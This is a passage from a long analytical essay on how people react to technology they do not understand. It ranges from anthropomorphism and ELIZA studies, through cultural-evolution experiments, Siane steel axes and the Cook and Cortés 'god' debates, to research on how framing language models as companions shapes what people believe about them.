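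A third study used brain scans to test whether people meant their ratings. Twenty-three volunteers memorised which of 32 gadgets were predictable, then lay in a scanner and rated how far each had a mind of its own. Waytz and colleagues report that the unpredictable gadgets engaged a brain network similar to the one people use when they think about other people's minds. Epley took this to mean that seeing a mind in a device "may not be mere metaphor". The scans suggest that people did more than notice that a gadget was unpredictable, but they don't show that people believed it had a mind, because people reading a novel also think about the minds of characters they know are invented.

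In later studies in the series, people anthropomorphized a thing more when they had an incentive to predict its behaviour correctly, and those who had anthropomorphized it found it more predictable and understandable. The second finding calls for caution because people can feel that they understand a thing without being able to predict it. Participants in the zipper experiments also felt that they understood. A chess player soon learns whether her guesses about the program are right, but someone who attributes a printer's faults to its mood may never test that explanation.

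### ELIZA and polite computer users

Chatbots combine all three factors. They produce human language, are hard to predict, and can offer company. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found in the 1960s that even a very simple program could affect people.

His program, ELIZA, searched each typed sentence for keywords and rearranged the words by rule. Given "It seems that you hate me", it could find the pattern "you … me" and put the word in between into a template to produce "What makes you think I hate you". If it found no keyword, it returned a stock phrase or went back to something the user had typed earlier. In its best-known version, it imitated a psychotherapist who mostly turns the patient's statements into questions. Weizenbaum explained this choice of role in his 1966 paper on the program. If a patient says that he went for a long boat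 ride and the psychiatrist replies, "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that she has some purpose in asking, not that she has never heard of boats. The user supplied the understanding that ELIZA lacked, much as Garfinkel's students supplied reasons for their adviser's random answers.

In the same paper, Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He also expected that once someone had explained such a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away". A story in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* seems to contradict this. His secretary had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew what it was, yet after a few exchanges she asked him to leave the room. When he proposed to record everyone's sessions, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. He concluded that a short exposure to a simple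 program could produce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people".

The story does not support such a strong conclusion. The secretary may have felt that something was listening to her, or she may have typed something private and not wanted her employer to read it. People keep their diaries private without thinking that paper understands them. Weizenbaum was worried by the reactions he described, but he did not count how many users reacted this way or ask them what they believed.

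In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University tested such observations in experiments, under the slogan "computers are social actors". In the best-known experiment, a computer gave people a lesson and then told them that it had taught them well. People who then rated its teaching on the same computer gave it better ratings than those who did so elsewhere, just as people are kinder about a teacher when the teacher is the one asking.

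The participants were experienced computer users who denied that they would ever be polite to a computer. Nass and Youngme Moon therefore argued in 2000 that people apply social rules to computers without thinking, rather than because they believe computers have minds. Asking people in a survey whether AI is conscious could not have revealed this, because the participants' polite behavior contradicted their stated beliefs.

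Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment in 2023 and found no such effect with desktop computers. She suggested that people may treat only new kinds of technology socially. This fits the second factor. The psychologist Daniel Berlyne, whom Waytz and colleagues cite, thought in 1950 that the urge to master something fades as it becomes familiar. But the groups in the original experiment were small, so the effect may have been weaker than it looked, or a chance result. One failed replication thirty years later is not enough to tell which explanation is right. Still, it makes the politeness experiment poor evidence for how people treat computers today, and researchers need to test chatbots separately.

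In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had participants chat for five minutes with a person and a program at the same time, then say which was the person. When GPT-4.5 had instructions to play a particular kind of character, participants picked it as the person 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real person. They picked ELIZA 23% of the time. The participants knew that one of the two was a machine and were trying to spot it, so their mistakes show how well a chatbot can imitate a person. The experiment does not show how people treat a chatbot when they know it is a program, as chatbot users usually do and Weizenbaum's secretary did.

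### Machines as kin

The views described so far treat a machine's mind as either a useful assumption or a possible mistake. *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an essay by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite, instead asks how people should relate to AI if they already count animals, land and stones among their relations. The essay draws on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought, and stresses that there is no single Indigenous view. It objects to a future in which people treat intelligent machines merely as tools or slaves.

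The Hawaiian discussion plays on *ʻāina*, the word for land, which begins with the letters AI, to suggest that people should treat AI as they would anything that feeds and supports them. The Lakota discussion begins with stones, which Lakota people regard as ancestors that can know, speak and help. A computer contains metals and minerals from the earth, so anyone who builds one already has obligations to those materials and to the places they come from.

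Lewis is a professor of computation arts and Kite is an artist who works with machine learning, so ignorance of computers does not explain this position. The machine also does not have to seem human. In the three-factor theory, people attribute human traits to a device when it puzzles them or when they are lonely. But a stone does not puzzle people or talk, and Lakota people who call it a relation are following a long tradition of thought about what they owe to the world around them.

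Misattribution requires a claim that could be false, such as "The chatbot will remember me tomorrow," which a user can check by looking at how the product stores past conversations. Someone who says "I owe this machine care, and I owe something to the land its metals came from" is stating how she intends to live. Others may argue that she has no such duty, but no fact about the machine's memory would show that she was mistaken.

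Not everything in the essay should be read as a statement about duty. Horton complained about scholars who defended religion against the charge of error by reading it as, in the words Keita quotes, "a species of poetic jollification". These scholars made believers look reasonable by denying that believers meant what they said. Many people who say that stones know things mean it as a claim about stones. Materialists will think the claim false, but people who think that spirit runs through all matter will not. Testing how well people predict a gadget's behavior cannot settle that disagreement, and neither can a survey that counts anyone who accepts the idea of a machine's inner life as confused.

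Someone who holds the kinship view can still be wrong about a particular machine. If she concludes that a chatbot is loyal to her because it is her relation, she makes the same mistake as the chess player who expected mercy, and a company that sells artificial companions has reason to encourage that mistake. The essay's argument leads instead to questions about who mined the metals and what the makers owe the miners. Asking those questions will probably teach her more about how the machine came to exist than calling it a tool and thinking no further about it.

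## The view that people put it to use without understanding it

Explaining a device takes effort, whether the explanation involves magic or a mind, and people can often use the device without one. They can try it, copy others who use it well, and remember how often it has worked. On this view, people explain the device later or never. Weber's streetcar passenger rode without knowing how the streetcar worked, although he assumed he could have asked an engineer.

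A stronger version of the view covers makers as well as users. According to the cultural niche hypothesis, people can improve a tool over generations without knowing why the improvements work, as long as each generation copies the better versions. Supporters of the rival cognitive niche hypothesis think people invent and pass on tools by reasoning about cause and effect, usually within a single lifetime.

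Henrich (2023) describes a party of 27 experienced frontiersmen who set off towards the Pacific and soon could not find food. They could not catch fish after their fishhook broke, and they failed to make the kinds of spears, weirs and canoes that local people used. Their general skill did not make up for their lack of local know-how. But we cannot tell from the story whether the local people understood why their weirs worked. Finding that out requires measuring performance and understanding separately.

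### A wheel that got faster

For an experiment in Lille, France, published in 2019, Maxime Derex and colleagues built a wheel with four spokes and a sliding weight of about 100 grams on each. Each weight could sit in any of 12 positions, giving 12⁴ = 20,736 possible arrangements. The wheel rolled on its axle down a sloping track about a metre long while a computer timed it.

The wheel's moment of inertia and the position of its centre of mass determine how fast it goes. The moment of inertia, *I*, grows as the weights move outwards, which makes the wheel harder to spin. If a balanced wheel of mass *m* rolls on an axle of radius *r* and drops through a height *h*, its speed *v* follows from the conservation of energy: *v*² = 2*gh* / (1 + *I*/*mr*²), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. A smaller *I* gives a faster wheel. The position of the centre of mass matters because a lopsided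 wheel, with its top and right-hand weights further out than the others, gets a better start. But moving weights outwards also increases *I*, so the best wheel is a compromise between a good start and a low moment of inertia.

Seventy students took part, in 14 chains of five. Each student had five attempts, choosing the weights' positions on a computer while an experimenter set the real weights. Everyone except the first student in a chain could see the previous student's last two wheels and their speeds. Students earned more if their own wheels and the next student's were fast. Afterwards, each student looked at ten pairs of wheels and predicted which in each pair would be faster, or said there would be no difference.

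| | First student in the chain | Fifth student in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Correct predictions out of 10 | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed about 70% of the gap between the first students' wheels and that speed. Understanding did not improve along the chains, as the fifth student did no better than the first. Students scored a little above the 3.3 correct answers expected by chance.

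Derex and colleagues ran another 14 chains in which students also passed on a written theory of up to 340 characters. These chains did not improve any faster, and their students understood the wheel hardly any better. Of the 56 students who inherited a theory, only six received one that covered both inertia and the centre of mass. Another 15 received a theory about inertia alone, 17 received one about the centre of mass alone, and 18 received an irrelevant one.

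The theories did change what people tried. Students who read that the weights should be close to the axle mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They did better than students without a theory on the questions about inertia, but worse on the questions about the centre of mass. Students who inherited a centre-of-mass theory showed the opposite pattern. Both groups probably did worse on the other property because they never saw what it did. Evidence for this is that students without a theory who happened to build only balanced wheels had the same gap in their knowledge. With two properties, the gain and the loss cancelled out. A bow has many more, so a bow maker who believed a theory about one of them might lose more understanding than he gained.

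Olivier Morin of the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History praised the experiment but did not think it refuted the cognitive niche hypothesis. People who learn a technique "do not tinker at random", he said in Scientific American's *Humans Can Improve Technology without Really Understanding It*. The students in Lille avoided wheels that would both start badly and roll slowly, so they must have had some useful intuitions.

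*Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) challenged the finding about understanding more directly. The researchers repeated the experiment with 90 people in Gothenburg, and the wheels again got faster. They also scored each written theory from 0 to 4, and the theories improved over the first four generations. Better theories were associated with faster wheels, but scores on the prediction test were related to neither. Högberg and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, because people had practised building wheels but were tested on comparing them.

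This criticism is only partly convincing. Someone who understands why a compact wheel is fast should be able to pick it out of a pair. Everyone in Gothenburg except the first person in each chain had also read the previous person's theory, so people could improve the theories by copying and editing them, much as they improved the wheels. Still, the result makes it harder to claim that nobody learned anything about how the wheel worked. In another version of the experiment, in Lyon, people who worked on the wheel without help from predecessors came to understand it better, which suggests that people can arrive at an explanation of something by using it.

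All three experiments indicate that people with a patchy understanding can build a better wheel than they could have designed from that understanding alone. A review of experiments on cultural evolution, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, concludes that improvement requires only "selective copying of successful solutions". It's less clear how far this applies outside the laboratory. The participants worked via a screen for about half an hour, and in Gothenburg many did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them.

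### Hadza bows

Hadza boys in northern Tanzania start making bows as young as three by imitating their elders, and as men they use bows to hunt most of the meat in their diet. When researchers measured ten Hadza men's shooting, about 70% of the energy stored in the drawn bow went into the arrow, similar to the figure for modern recurve bows.

In *The role of causal knowledge in the evolution of traditional technology*, Harris, Boyd and Wood (2021) compared what skilled bow makers believed with what engineering research has shown. They interviewed 64 men aged 15 to 77 in five camps (Arizona State University, *Researchers take aim at the evolution of traditional technologies*, 2021). They asked, for example, whether an arrow would fly faster, slower or at the same speed if the bow took more force to draw or the string sat further from the bow.

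The Hadza bow makers understood some of the trade-offs but not others. There was no statistical evidence that older men understood more than younger ones, or that any individuals knew significantly more than the rest. Some of the design choices seemed to follow custom. The Lyon participants learned something about their wheel by working on it, but decades of making and shooting bows do not seem to have taught the Hadza men the trade-offs they didn't understand.

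The study may underestimate what the men know, because an interview tests what a man can predict in words, and a bow maker who gives the wrong answer may still make the right adjustment with his hands. That possibility would not support the idea that good bows require explicit causal knowledge. Harris also found that people were more likely to understand some features of Hadza bows and arrows than others, and he does not regard the two hypotheses as mutually exclusive.

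The maker of a Hadza bow can inspect every part of it, and the bow is hard to understand only because its properties affect one another in ways that are difficult to work out. People who receive a tool from another society, by contrast, took no part in developing it and may never meet anyone who did.

### What people take from strangers

Anthropologists call such changes acculturation. *Memorandum for the Study of Acculturation* (Redfield, Linton and Herskovits, 1936) gives the standard definition, in which continuous first-hand contact may change the culture "of either or both groups". The definition does not assume that the weaker group will come to resemble the stronger one. The memorandum also lists topics for fieldworkers to collect data on.

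The psychologist John Berry later classified approaches to acculturation by what people want. *Integration and Multiculturalism* (Berry, 2011) distinguishes how far people want to keep their own group's culture and identity from how far they want to deal daily with other groups in the larger society. Treating each as a yes-or-no question gives four possible strategies.

| | Wants contact with the larger society | Does not want contact |
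|---|---|---|
| **Wants to keep own culture** | Integration | Separation |
| **Does not want to keep own culture** | Assimilation | Marginalization |

Textbooks sometimes change the second question in Berry's model, which asks whether people want relationships with the other group. Maricopa Community Colleges' *Berry’s Model of Acculturation* says it is about adopting or rejecting the host culture. The difference matters for technology because someone can use a foreigner's axe every day without wanting any contact with the foreigner.

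The main criticism of Berry's scheme is that it makes acculturation look like a free choice by the newcomers or the minority. A family can't integrate if employers won't hire them and neighbours won't speak to them. In the 1990s, Richard Bourhis and colleagues proposed a model that also considers what the host society wants. It splits marginalization in two, because a person who turns away from both cultures may feel lost between them or may not care to define herself by any group.

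Berry can reply that his two questions also apply to the larger society, whose members can be asked whether they want minorities to keep their cultures and whether they want to mix with them. In *Intercultural relations and acculturation in the Pacific region*, he also calls for mutual accommodation, which means that integration places demands on both sides. This answers the complaint that the scheme ignores the host society, although the names of the four strategies still suggest a choice.

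In *Acculturation*, Sam and Berry (2010) report that people who integrate are often better adapted, in well-being and everyday competence, than those who follow the other strategies. This doesn't prove that integration helps them, since people who are already doing well may find it easier to take part in two cultures.

The scheme also classifies people by their general attitude, but people usually adopt foreign things one at a time. Guarnaccia and Hausmann-Stabile, in *Acculturation and Its Discontents*, urge anthropologists to return to the concept of acculturation. Fieldwork can show which goods people accept and what they do with them, as it did for the Siane of highland New Guinea.

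### Steel axes among the Siane

The Siane used only stone tools when prospectors first crossed their land in 1933. Twenty years later, steel had completely replaced stone. Salisbury-Rowswell (1957) studied how this happened in *Economic Change among the Siane Tribes of New Guinea*, later published as *From Stone to Steel* under the name Richard Salisbury. Most of the Siane had little direct contact with Europeans until 1945, so the first steel axes came mainly through neighbouring peoples. Strictly speaking, the Siane took up steel before their acculturation to Europeans began.

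Not everyone wanted steel at first. In 1930, across the river from Siane territory, prospectors offered a man a steel axe for a pig. He refused, then eagerly accepted a strip of small shells instead. Highlanders already gave shells to other clans at weddings and peacemakings. The Siane treated their first steel axes as valuables of the same kind, and prominent men collected them. But each of these men needed only one axe for his own work, and other men had the right to borrow tools he was not using. Through borrowing and exchange, steel soon reached every man.

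Salisbury-Rowswell measured the effect by recording what 12 men of one village did, following three at a time over nine weeks in 1953. He estimated how men had spent their time twenty years earlier from what people told him. They said clearing and fencing a garden had taken three or four times as long with stone tools, so a job that took 10 to 15 days in 1953 had once taken 30 to 45.

| Share of a man's time | With stone axes (estimated) | With steel axes (1953) |
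|---|---|---|
| Gardening, building and crafts | 81% | 50% |
| Ceremonies, court cases, fighting and visits | 9% | 24% |
| Government work, mission services and football | 0% | 17% |
| Sickness | 10% | 10% |

The figures for stone depend on people's memories and on the assumption that sickness had not changed. The ratio is plausible, because people at Mount Hagen, elsewhere in the highlands, felled trees about four times faster with steel. The 1953 figures probably understate ordinary work, because they come from a small sample of people, none of whom built a house that season.

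The Siane already had enough food, so they did not use the time they saved to grow much more. Whole villages began to attend weddings that had once drawn only close kin and one or two prominent men. Fighting seems to have increased too. Salisbury-Rowswell recorded three large wars between 1938 and 1945, with villages burned and clans driven out, compared with four burnings in the previous 25 years. However, people may remember recent wars better. Women's tools had not changed, so they still spent about 80% of their time on gardening, pigs, cooking and other subsistence work.

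The Siane used money selectively as well. They counted pound notes as valuables, which could go into a bride-price, and coins as small luxuries, which could be given to a departing guest. Most men did not think of notes and coins as interchangeable, and many would call any six coins "six shillings", whatever their size. By a banker's standards they misunderstood money, but they could use it at once in exchanges they already knew how to conduct. The distinction between notes and coins caused trouble only when young men came back from paid work on the coast and wanted to change their notes for shillings.

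The case shows that people can adopt a foreign technology quickly, for their own purposes, without first learning how its makers produce it or what they use it for. It is weaker evidence about technology people cannot understand, because a man who had used a stone axe all his life could see how a steel one cut. The only thing hidden from him was how to make steel. Adoption also did not always go so smoothly. Among the Yir Yoront of northern Australia, steel axes upset relations of authority that had depended on stone ones.

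### Dealing with a black box

Chatbots are much more opaque to their users than steel axes are. In *Answer engines and other communication partners*, the sociologist Elena Esposito argues that people can still communicate with chatbots without understanding them, because people have always communicated with black boxes. People cannot see what others are thinking, and are often unsure what is going on in their own minds, but they still hold conversations, consult doctors and sign contracts.

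Esposito places chatbots in a long history of communication. Writing let people reach others who were far away or not yet born, and print let them reach strangers. Catalogues and then search engines helped readers search the resulting mass of texts. Someone who uses a search engine still communicates with whoever wrote the page she opens, but a chatbot often gives her an answer that no person had put together in that form, so she is communicating with the program itself. In Esposito's view, she doesn't need to decide whether the program understands her. Its answers are useful because they draw on the intelligence of the people who wrote the training data and on her own intelligence in wording the question.

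Dennett's chess player predicted the program by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. Esposito's user can assume less and choose her partner and sources to suit the task. She already does this with people, since she minds inaccuracy more in a doctor than in a comedian. Similarly, she can tell a search-connected chatbot to use a medical database for a question about symptoms and a discussion forum for gossip. Choosing well makes mistakes less likely but doesn't rule them out.

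The comparison falls short because other people are black boxes of a familiar kind. A patient knows roughly what it is like to be unsure, and she knows that her doctor could lose his licence. Esposito accepts that the chatbot is not another self, that its empathy is simulated, and that it has no access to the world beyond its data. The chatbot has to respond even when those data are inadequate, and it may then describe a scientific paper that does not exist as confidently as one that does. A user's experience with people therefore does not help her judge when to doubt it. She can learn that only from its record, and only if she finds out which answers were wrong.

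### Where trial and error fails

Learning by trial and error requires quick, visible feedback. In Lille the wheel took less than half a minute to reach the end of the track, and its speed then appeared on the screen. A man with a new axe sees the cut after one stroke. When the result is slow or invisible, people can draw the wrong conclusion from trial and error.

*How should people approach traditions?*, from the University of Notre Dame, describes such a case, which the evolutionary biologist Joseph Henrich uses to open a chapter on traditions. Bitter manioc is a root crop that releases cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash it, and leave part of it to stand for days before baking. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, but the remaining cyanide can poison people over years. A woman who skipped the extra steps as an experiment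 would save hours of work, see that her family stayed healthy, and conclude that the steps were useless. In this case, people are safer copying the whole procedure than experimenting with it.

The history of the Siane includes both kinds of feedback. After the first Europeans passed through, some men collected the visitors' tin lids and scraps of paper, took them for relics of the dead, and held ceremonies to turn them into shells. The ceremonies produced no shells, and within weeks, according to Salisbury-Rowswell, people concluded that the visitors were men. In 1944 and 1945 a dysentery epidemic killed up to a fifth of the adult men in some villages. People blamed the deaths on sorcery, and they could see nothing that would have corrected them, because nobody can watch an infection pass between people. They still asked Europeans for medical help, which shows that they could seek a remedy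 without changing their explanation.

Rare failures cause a different problem. Suppose a device fails at random, on average once in 1,000 uses. Someone who uses it 100 times has about a 90% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) of seeing no failures, and she would need about 3,000 uses to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. After 100 uses without a failure, she can reasonably think well of the device, but she has little basis for deciding whether to rely on it when one failure would be a disaster. People who pool their experience can do better if they report failures as readily as successes.

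Past success can also mislead people when conditions change. According to *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, a person who copies a technique without knowing the reasons for it may succeed as long as the situation stays the same. If her materials run out or she has a new task, she will often need to know why the technique worked in order to adapt it. Skill with one tool can even be a handicap with another. In tree-felling experiments at Draved in Denmark, museum staff who had no experience with steel axes did better with flint axes than professional woodcutters, whose technique suited steel.

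Chatbot users face all these difficulties, but how much depends on what they ask. Someone who asks for a bread recipe finds out the same day whether it works, while someone who asks whether to move her pension may wait twenty years to see the result, and even then she won't know what would have happened if she had left it alone.

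## The view that the mystery is made by observers and sellers

Most evidence about how people react to technology they don't understand is secondhand. Weizenbaum told his secretary's story for her, and an anthropologist recorded the Siane ceremonies with tin lids about twenty years after they took place. On this view, reports of awe are often better evidence about the people who write them, or profit from them, than about the people who supposedly felt it.

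Writers may have invented or exaggerated the awe, or people may have felt it because someone encouraged them to. Historians have examined whether writers made up the awe described in accounts of James Cook and Hernán Cortés. Researchers who study AI can also test whether encouragement has an effect, by showing people different messages and then asking what they believe.

### Captain Cook and Lono

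Cook, a British navigator, anchored in Kealakekua Bay on the island of Hawaiʻi in January 1779, during the Makahiki, a New Year festival for Lono. Lono was an *akua* (often translated as "god") associated with fertility. Priests led Cook through ceremonies at a temple, commoners lay face down as he passed, and people called him Lono, which the British wrote as "Orono" or "Erono". He left in early February but soon came back. On 14 February he tried to take the island's ruler, Kalaniʻōpuʻu, hostage to get back a stolen boat, and Hawaiians killed him in the fight that followed.

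The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins argued in the 1980s that Hawaiians had received Cook as a manifestation of the god Lono. During the Makahiki festival, people carried an image of Lono around the island, and the king then took over the god's powers of fertility for humanity's benefit. Sahlins saw Cook's unexpected return as reversing the politics of the festival, and his death as its ritual sequel.

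In *Captain Cook at Hawaii*, Sahlins (1989) relied partly on what Hawaiians said after Cook was killed. Two priests defied the chiefs and smuggled a piece of Cook's body out to the British. The priests asked when the Erono would return and what he would do to them. Lieutenant James King recorded the question. William Bligh, who hated King, denied that anyone had asked it, but two other members of the expedition confirmed it. A trader heard the same question in 1791, and a midshipman who visited soon afterwards wrote that Hawaiians still called Cook "the Orono".

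Sahlins was answering Danish scholars who thought that Hawaiian students at an American mission school had invented Cook's divinity in the 1830s. The early journals make that very unlikely. They are weaker evidence of what Hawaiians believed while Cook was alive, because his death may have changed how Hawaiians thought of him.

In *The Apotheosis of Captain Cook* (1992), the Sri Lankan anthropologist Gananath Obeyesekere doubted that Hawaiians had created a European god and wrote that "the Europeans created him for them". In his account, Hawaiians gave Cook the title of a chief because Kalaniʻōpuʻu wanted his help in a war against Maui. Obeyesekere believed that Hawaiians and Europeans shared a "practical rationality", the ability to think a problem through by practical criteria.

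Obeyesekere had three main kinds of evidence. First, by his count, only two of the expedition's journal-keepers described Hawaiians as taking Cook for more than a man, and the official edition of the voyage hinted at this more strongly than King's original journal did. Second, the later Hawaiian histories showed the influence of missionaries. Third, European travellers often expected to be worshipped. Even before landing at Tahiti in the 1760s, sailors with Samuel Wallis thought the Tahitians saw them as demigods. Obeyesekere later added the case of Francis Drake, who was sure that the Miwok of California took his men for gods, although he did not know their language.

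Sahlins replied in *How "Natives" Think* (1995) that different cultures have different rationalities. He accused Obeyesekere of replacing what Hawaiians had said with Western common sense, and so of silencing the people he meant to defend. The philosopher Ian Hacking wrote in *Aloha, aloha*, a review of the book, that he had at first leaned towards Obeyesekere but came to think Sahlins was probably right.

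Borofsky (1997), in *Cook, Lono, Obeyesekere, and Sahlins*, checked the two books against their sources and found that Obeyesekere had used documents selectively and sometimes misrepresented Sahlins. He also objected that the British reported people taking Cook for a god nowhere in Polynesia except Hawaii, which is odd if they carried the myth with them. Obeyesekere answered that people prostrated themselves and called Cook Lono only in Hawaii, so the British had nothing to misread elsewhere. This is a fair answer, but in giving it Obeyesekere concedes that Hawaiians treated Cook unusually, and it is harder to establish what they meant by it.

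The Hawaiians who called Cook Lono probably did not all mean the same thing. Borofsky points out that commoners prostrated themselves but chiefs did not, and chiefs often exchanged gifts with Cook more or less as equals. The priests of Lono fed the British and stayed loyal to them throughout, while the warrior chiefs looked after their own interests. One chief looking for "our Arrona" (Lono) boarded the wrong ship.

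In a comment on Borofsky's article, the artist Herb Kawainui Kāne objected to the word "god". Polynesians did not separate the natural from the supernatural, and an *akua* could be an invisible spirit or a living person of immense power. King had learned that Lono was also a title, and another man who held it received the same prostrations as Cook. Kāne compared this to Catholics regarding the pope as a manifestation of Christ without thinking he is Christ.

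If Kāne is right, the difference between "a chief called Lono" and "a manifestation of Lono" is smaller than the dispute suggests. Scholars still disagree about how much divinity the title implied, who accepted the priests' view of Cook, and whether the Makahiki of 1779 already had the form that later writers described. But neither side gives much support to the idea that Hawaiians took Cook for a god because they couldn't explain his technology. Sahlins bases his explanation mainly on the festival and its rituals. Kāne, like Obeyesekere, thinks the king may have wanted the visitors' weapons on his side.

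### Cortés and the "white gods"

In popular histories, the Mexica of Tenochtitlan, often called Aztecs, mistook Cortés for the god Quetzalcoatl, who had promised to return from the east in 1519, the year Cortés landed. *Burying the White Gods* (Townsend, 2003) traced how this story developed. Cortés's letters are the only surviving account that an eyewitness certainly wrote during the conquest, and he never says in them that anyone took him for a god. This omission is evidence against the story because he filled the letters with claims that helped his case with the king, though a Catholic might have hesitated to report that people worshipped him.

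Francisco López de Gómara, who had been Cortés's chaplain and secretary in Spain but had never been to the Americas, was one of the first to make the claim in print. In 1552 he wrote that Indians who came to stare at the Spaniards said, "These men are gods!" The full story of Quetzalcoatl's return appeared only in the 1560s, in the Florentine Codex, a history that the friar Bernardino de Sahagún compiled with assistants who were Nahuas, or speakers of the Mexica's language. Some details do not fit, such as the codex's account that people had already taken an earlier Spanish captain for Quetzalcoatl in 1518, a year too soon for the prophecy.

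Like Europeans, Sahagún's assistants had a reason to tell the story. They were sons and grandsons of the city's priests and nobles, and Townsend thinks that omens and a prophecy helped them explain why their families had failed to stop the invasion.

Nahuas called the Spaniards *teotl*, which the Spaniards translated as "god". They needed a word for strangers who had no known city or rank, and *teotl* could also mean a powerful, capricious being or a person who played a god in a ceremony. Cortés took advantage of the word. He once sent some local allies off with Heredia, a lame old musketeer with one blind eye and a scarred face, as a *teotl* who would kill their enemies. Heredia fired into the air as he walked through the forest. The soldier Bernal Díaz told the story as a joke. When people later learned to call the Spaniards Christians instead, some Spaniards complained.

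The Mexica seem to have studied the newcomers closely. Their ruler, Moctezuma, had the coast watched after Spanish ships first appeared in 1517, and when Cortés landed, Moctezuma sent painters to record the numbers of men, horses and boats. During the war, Mexica warriors used captured lances, made extra-long spears to bring down horsemen, and paddled their canoes in zigzags so that gunners could not aim. They also tried to use captured crossbowmen as marksmen or teachers, but the bolts went astray. When they captured a cannon, they had neither the ammunition nor the skill to fire it, so they sank it in the lake to stop the Spaniards from getting it back.

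Cortés wrote that a catapult his men had built terrified the city, although it never worked. In the Nahua account, the stone fell almost straight down behind the marketplace, and the Spaniards argued and jabbed their fingers in one another's faces.

Much of this evidence also comes from the Florentine Codex. Townsend rejects the book's opening but accepts this part, with good reason. The old men who spoke to Sahagún's assistants could have fought in the battles when they were young, but they would not have heard what Moctezuma told his advisers. The evidence that the Mexica took Cortés for a god is still much weaker than the evidence about Cook, because López de Gómara published the claim more than thirty years after the landing, while King kept his journal during the voyage.

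Other scholars have raised similar doubts. The New York Review of Books discusses a later history by Matthew Restall, who calls European accounts of the conquest "mythistories" because they were based on real events but shaped for political gain. The anthropologist Lamont Lindstrom has argued that outsiders who write about "cargo cults" project their own longings onto Melanesians.

### Enchanted determinism

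In 1965 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI research to alchemy to undermine its practitioners' confidence. In *Enchanted Determinism*, Campolo and Crawford (2020) found leading researchers using similar language about their own field. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said that deep learning, the method of training many-layered networks that also produces language models, was "still a kind of magic" because nobody could fully explain why it worked so well. François Chollet of Google criticised the makeshift ways researchers adjust their programs as "folklore and magic spells".

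Campolo and Crawford use the term "enchanted determinism" for talk that presents an AI system as impossible to explain yet able to predict things about people very accurately. Weber thought that faith in calculation had driven out mysterious forces, but people who talk this way treat calculation itself as a mysterious force. Campolo and Crawford distinguish this from ordinary hype, which covers up a product's failures, because people talk this way when a system succeeds.

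One of Campolo and Crawford's examples is AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. A reporter for *Wired* called one of its moves beautiful and wrote of "moments of genius", and Lee said he was speechless. DeepMind's chief executive later compared a successor program's play to "chess from another dimension". Campolo and Crawford reply that AlphaGo was doing mathematical optimisation on a scale far beyond any human player.

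That is true, but it does not explain why AlphaGo preferred that move to another. DeepMind benefited from Lee's astonishment but did not invent it. Lee was one of the people best able to judge the move, and he had just lost, so he had no reason to advertise the program.

Their argument is stronger for a 2018 study by Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University, who used photographs from a dating website to build a system that predicted whether people were gay or straight. They reported that it was right 81% of the time for men and 71% for women, compared with 61% and 54% for human judges, and concluded that faces hold more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. But the judges were online workers, whose scores are weak evidence of what people in general can do. Dating photographs also show grooming, pose and lighting, so the scores alone are not enough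 to identify what the system detected. Wang and Kosinski needed to explain what caused the system's results, but they appealed to superhuman perception instead.

Such talk can also benefit companies by letting them say that nobody is to blame for the harm a system does, because nobody could have understood it. In *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic*, Williams (2024) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" helps developers claim that they have built something very powerful for which they bear no responsibility. In 2022 Georgetown University's Center on Privacy and Technology announced that it would stop using the term, along with "machine learning", because both mislead the public.

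These critics show that experts, reporters and companies describe AI as magical, and that companies stand to gain from this description. They do not measure how much the public believes it.

### Machines, tools and companions

Psychologists and computer scientists at Princeton and Stanford tested the effect of such messages. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with American adults who had no special knowledge of AI or computer science.

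For the first study, in November 2024, researchers made three videos of just under five minutes, based on Dennett's three stances. One presented language models as machines and explained how they generate text. Another presented them as tools and described the tasks they suit. The third presented them as companions with intentions. The videos shared a narrator, an introduction, a conclusion and an explanation of how the models learn from data. The researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch one of the videos or none. Everyone then rated from 1 to 7 to what extent language models had each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

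| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| All 40 capacities | 2.76 | 2.40 |
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Physiological capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

The companion video raised the cognitive and emotional ratings by about half a point each. The effect remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, so viewers were not simply repeating what they had heard. The machine and tool videos did not noticeably change beliefs about mental capacities. Viewers of the companion video did not trust the models' answers more, rating their trust at 4.31 out of 7, compared with 4.77 among viewers of the tool video.

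In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with 604 new participants and added a test of reliance. The companion video again raised the ratings. Participants also answered eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, after reading a response from a fictional language model called Theta. Half of Theta's responses were correct, and half of the correct responses and half of the incorrect ones contained a contradiction. For example, a response might include the claims that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and that diving there is banned. The researchers measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as Theta.

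The videos did not reliably change how much people relied on Theta overall. In all four groups, people agreed with it between 74% and 77% of the time. Their agreement dropped from 85% for consistent responses to 62% for contradictory ones. The drop was larger among people who had watched the machine video, from 87% to 57%.

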